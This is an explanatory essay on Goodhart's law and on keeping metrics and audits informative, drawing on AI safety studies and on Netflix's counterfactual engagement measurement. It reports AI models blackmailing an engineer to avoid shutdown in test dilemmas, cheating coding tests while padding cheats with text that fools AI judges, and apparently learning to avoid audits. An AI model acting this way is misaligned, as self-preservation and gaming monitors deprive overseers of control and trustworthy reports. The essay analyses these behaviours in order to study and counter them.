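The simplest precaution is to train on one measure and check the result with another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using models from the AI company Anthropic. The test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered this to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling that data lowered it to about 1%.

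Training on dilemmas like those in this test made the problem look nearly solved on the test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They got better results by training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. This training matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model had the best overall score on an older version of the audit.

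The audits were Anthropic's own and covered a limited set of failures, so they could also have missed something. The dilemma test wasn't fully independent of the advice training either, because the researchers used it to compare several training datasets. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that a test stops being independent if developers keep using its overall results to choose which version to keep or when to stop training, even if no model trains on its questions.

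A company that keeps a metric separate also gives up any improvement that training on the metric could have brought. If the video company has only one good survey of viewers and reserves it for checks, it has to train on a worse measure.

### Measures with different weaknesses

Replacing the questions in a test helps if a system has adapted to the old ones, but not if it has learned what the judge rewards. *Optimizing the Score* describes a production system whose revised instructions copied the vocabulary an AI judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The same judge would probably have passed answers to new questions just as readily. The precision figure exposed the problem because it didn't depend on the judge's preferences.

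Checking the system with a judge it was not trained against may not be enough. In the coding experiments, even judges that Wong and colleagues never used in training became less accurate, although the size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from only three runs. The way the models cheated suggests a reason. Under the judge's penalties, the share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and cheats with such explanations were slightly more likely to fool the judge. The same reassuring text could easily mislead another language model, but it would not affect the problem's real tests, which only run the code.

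This result is compatible with Anthropic's because the automated audits tested the model in new situations, whereas the unused judges scored the same answers for the same thing as the original judge. Separation therefore works best when the second measure uses a different method from the first.

If three monitors each miss 20% of harmful clips and their misses are independent, only 0.8% of harmful clips escape all three. If all three miss the same clips, 20% still escape. A company could reduce this overlap by combining a viewer survey, trained reviewers and records of what viewers did next.

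Manheim gives a similar warning about schools. Testing more subjects reduces the pressure to neglect them, but it takes up more teaching time and doesn't help if students cheat on all the tests. Human judgement can catch problems that a formula misses, though people can win good ratings by flattering the rater. Each extra measure creates another way to game the system, and someone has to look for it.

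### Secret, rotating and random metrics

Keeping a metric secret mainly affects people. A publisher who doesn't know how a platform scores posts can't write for the formula, but can still try to write good posts. According to Manheim, secrecy requires that people understand the goal without being able to guess the measure, and that the company collect the data without revealing what it is looking for.

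People gradually work out a secret metric by seeing what earns rewards. Suppose a platform scores posts by a secret weighted sum of ten features and shows publishers the total. A publisher needs only ten posts with suitably different features to solve for all ten weights. Noisy scores would require more posts, but a large publisher has thousands. Employees may also leak the formula, especially if their own bonuses depend on the results. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work better when an organisation uses them once and then replaces them, as schools do with exam papers. Even then, students who know the usual style of question have an advantage.

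A secret formula gives even less protection against a training algorithm that receives the score as a reward, because the algorithm can use trial and error to find actions that raise the score, even without a description of the formula.

Checking a randomly chosen metric can make gaming unprofitable even when everyone knows the possible metrics. Suppose a platform can check four kinds of harm, and a publisher earns 10 points for a good score on the harm it checks. Faking a good score on one harm takes effort worth 3 points. If the platform always checks that harm, faking gains the publisher 7 points. If it picks one of the four at random, the expected reward is 2.5 points, so faking loses half a point on average. An honest improvement that takes effort worth 8 points but reduces all four harms still gains 2 points, whichever harm the platform checks.

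But an honest publisher who can fix only one harm, and only by giving up 3 points, also loses half a point overall and may not bother. Random weights can also give too much importance to minor harms and make rewards seem arbitrary. A company that rotates its survey questions each quarter can't easily tell whether things are improving. Keeping a few questions constant would let it track the trend, but people could then adapt to those questions.

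Another option is to choose part of the metric after people have acted. The platform might announce that it will discard any measure that shows signs of gaming, which gives publishers a reason not to game it. Manheim's main concern is that this gives whoever chooses too much discretion. The platform can limit that discretion by publishing the procedure in advance and having an outsider apply it, but publishers still have to wait for feedback.

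### The arithmetic of audits

Random checks by human reviewers serve two purposes. They estimate how common a harm is, and they can deter people from gaming a metric.

To estimate the rate of harm, reviewers must sample from all views. If they check only the clips that viewers report, a feed that discourages reporting also reduces how much harm they review. If they check 3,000 random views and find nothing harmful, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of harm reviewers can recognise is below 0.1%. At two minutes a view, this check takes 100 hours.

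To see when audits deter gaming, let $g$ be the gain from gaming, $L$ the loss if an audit catches it, and $p$ the chance that this happens. Gaming does not pay when

$$pL > g$$

Suppose a creator earns an extra £50 from a clip by faking engagement. The company audits 2% of clips and its reviewers recognise half of the fakes, so $p$ is 1%. To deter the creator, the loss from being caught must exceed £5,000. If the worst the company can do is close a channel worth £2,000, it must raise $p$ above 2.5% by auditing more than 5% of clips. If reviewers can't recognise the fakes, $p$ is zero and no penalty is large enough.

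A ranking model has no channel to lose, so if an audit's results appear only in a report, $L$ is zero for the model and its behaviour won't change unless engineers act. To deter the model, the company must subtract the penalty from the model's reward. The audit then becomes part of the reward, so training can exploit the audit's mistakes as it does a monitor's, and the company needs another measure to check the audit.

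*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits of this kind on Wong and colleagues' coding task, where an undetected cheat earns 3.5 points, 3 more than a failed attempt. A reliable but resource-intensive check could cover only about a third of the passing answers.

| Answers audited | Reward for a caught cheat | Loss $L$ | Chance $p$ | $pL$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
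| Chosen at random | −2.5 | 6 | 1/3 | 2 | 36% to 56% of answers still cheated late in training |
| All passes in the chosen groups | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | No better than choosing groups at random |
| All passes in the chosen groups | −0.25 | 3.75 | 1 | 3.75 | Cheating suppressed, in one run |
| All passes in the chosen groups | −2.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 | Cheating near zero in all three runs |

The results fit the inequality, with $g = 3$. The targeted rules audited groups of answers to the same problem, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed, because training reinforces an undetected cheat most strongly there. The successful rule in the last row used about half as many audits as the random rules, because there were fewer passing answers to check as cheating disappeared. It relied on a check that the model could not fool, which is not guaranteed with human reviewers or AI judges.

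The inequality also implies that only the product $pL$ matters, so a company could save money by auditing rarely and punishing heavily, as the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime predicts. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using small chatbots trained with reward models. When they held the expected fine constant and raised the share of audited answers from 2% to 20%, a separate AI judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers about 4 percentage points more often. Rare audits with heavy fines were barely better than no audits.

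A training algorithm learns only from fines it receives, whereas people can avoid a fine after reading about it. The chatbots' training compared eight answers to each prompt. If 2% of answers were audited, only 15% of prompts would have at least one audited answer, compared with 83% if 20% were audited. More frequent audits may also have helped because each audited answer received a more accurate score as well as any fine.

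In this experiment, random audits worked as well per audit as targeted ones. The targeted rule checked answers that one reward model scored much higher than another did, and slightly more answers than expected fell just below its threshold. This small excess suggests that the chatbots were learning to avoid audits. Targeting can save money, as it did for Li and colleagues, but some random audits are needed to show what the targeting rule misses.

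### Netflix's counterfactual measurement

A metric can also mislead because it mixes the quality of an item with the recommender's skill in choosing who sees it. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix separates the two. Part of Netflix's system deliberately varies what it shows and records the probability of each choice, so analysts can give more weight to results from choices the system rarely made.

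Suppose an app has 1,000 documentary fans and 1,000 other viewers. It shows one documentary to 900 of the fans, and 20% of them click. It also shows it to 100 of the other viewers, and 4% of them click.

| | Shown to | Clicks | Clicks divided by probability of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 900 | 180 | 200 |
| Others | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 184 | 240 |

The raw click rate is 18.4%. The weighted rate, an estimate of how many would click if everyone saw the documentary, is 12%, or 240 of the 2,000 viewers. The difference comes from good targeting. If a new model targeted people badly, the raw rate would fall while the weighted rate stayed at 12%, which would show that the documentary was not the cause.

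Netflix also estimates how much engagement it would lose if it removed an item and the recommender showed its next choice instead. If 12% of viewers click on a documentary and 11% would click on its replacement, the documentary adds only one percentage point. For items that only some viewers can receive, Guo and colleagues multiply this gain by the share of viewers who can receive them. A row of titles that adds 4 points for 5% of viewers contributes 0.2 points overall, less than the 0.4 points from a row that adds 0.5 points for 80%.

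To test the method, Netflix removed rows from its home page in 11 A/B tests. The estimates explained 82% of the variation in the measured losses. This agreement is good, but it comes from few tests, and Guo and colleagues tried several versions of the calculation before choosing one. If agreement with the same tests influenced their choice, the 82% figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy.

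The estimates also helped engineers discover that the system was assigning some of one title's positive results incorrectly, because that title's figure suddenly dropped while those of similar titles stayed stable. A holdout group can show the combined effect of many launches, but it wouldn't have shown which title was affected.

The video company could do the same calculation with reports instead of clicks to learn whether removing angry rants would reduce reports or just lead to viewers seeing something equally upsetting. It would need to show some viewers clips that it expects them to like less. It would also need a lot of data, because a clip shown with a probability of one in 10,000 counts 10,000 times when it does appear. Netflix limits how much such a rare observation can count and requires at least 100 observations of each row.

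Goodhart's law can affect counterfactual estimates too. Netflix feeds these estimates back to the people who choose titles and build models, in what Guo and colleagues call a "flywheel". This feedback is useful, but it also creates pressure to raise the estimates. Even an accurate estimate of how many clicks a title adds doesn't show whether those clicks benefited viewers.

### Review triggers and changelogs

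A company that sees a bad reading just before a launch has a strong incentive to explain it away. It can guard against this by deciding beforehand what would force a review. The Reward Reports that Gilbert and colleagues propose include a date for the next routine review and a list of events that would bring it forward, such as a performance or oversight metric crossing a safety threshold, or a group of affected people using its power to demand an audit. For BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues also suggest asking which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation.

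The threshold has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose a metric's weekly readings follow a bell curve around a stable average. A threshold two standard deviations above the average gives about one false alarm a year. A company with 20 such metrics would hold about 24 needless reviews a year, and people might stop taking them seriously. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to one or two, but misses smaller problems. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline, rather than only with the week before, helps catch slow changes. If reports rise by 0.5% a week, no single week looks unusual, but after a year they are about 30% higher.

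Thresholds can also become targets. Manheim cites Steven Shorrock's observation that airlines treated the legal maximum for crews' working hours as a target. Some crews may have worked more than before the limit existed. A video company might similarly let reports rise to just below the level that triggers a review. Manheim also describes a British phonics test that was useful for finding children at risk of reading difficulties, until it became a way to grade teachers and schools.

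The changelog in a Reward Report can help detect this kind of drift because it records each change to the system, when it happened and what prompted it. If the log gives reports per thousand views as the reason for 40 of the last 50 changes, reports have become a performance metric, even if the company calls them something else. The log works only if engineers give their real reasons, and keeping it takes time. A trigger only starts a review, so someone must also have the authority to stop or reverse a change.

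### Does a clean metric prevent anything?

Even with these precautions, people disagree about how much to use a metric that they want to keep informative. A metric that never affects a decision stays informative, but it prevents no harm. AI researchers disagree about this for tools that examine a model's internal workings. Nanda (2026) argues in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* that researchers should study whether such tools can improve training. A commenter repeats the common objection that developers need the tools as an independent test of whether a model is safe.

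Using a metric only to reject bad versions reduces distortion, but it also reduces the improvement. In the earlier example of a noisy survey, where true effects and errors each had a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of 100 versions raised real satisfaction by about 1.8 points, and error inflated the survey score by about another 1.8. Using the survey only to reject the worst 5% raises real satisfaction by about 0.08 points and adds 0.08 points of error. In this model, a company can't get the improvement without an equal amount of distortion.

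Preventing disasters requires much less use of the metric than finding the best version. A version that truly lowers satisfaction by 5 points would fail the 5% rule more than 99% of the time. This supports *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, which favours using a detector to reject finished models instead of training on it. Rejection works less well if nearly all versions are bad, or if the harmful ones also cause errors that make them look better.

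*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* advises holding some measures in reserve, so a company with two good surveys could use one to choose between versions and the other only for vetoes. Repeated vetoes would still make the reserve survey less reliable. If its errors persist from one version to the next, 200 launches under the 5% rule would make its score about 15 points too favourable, so the company should plan to replace it long before then.
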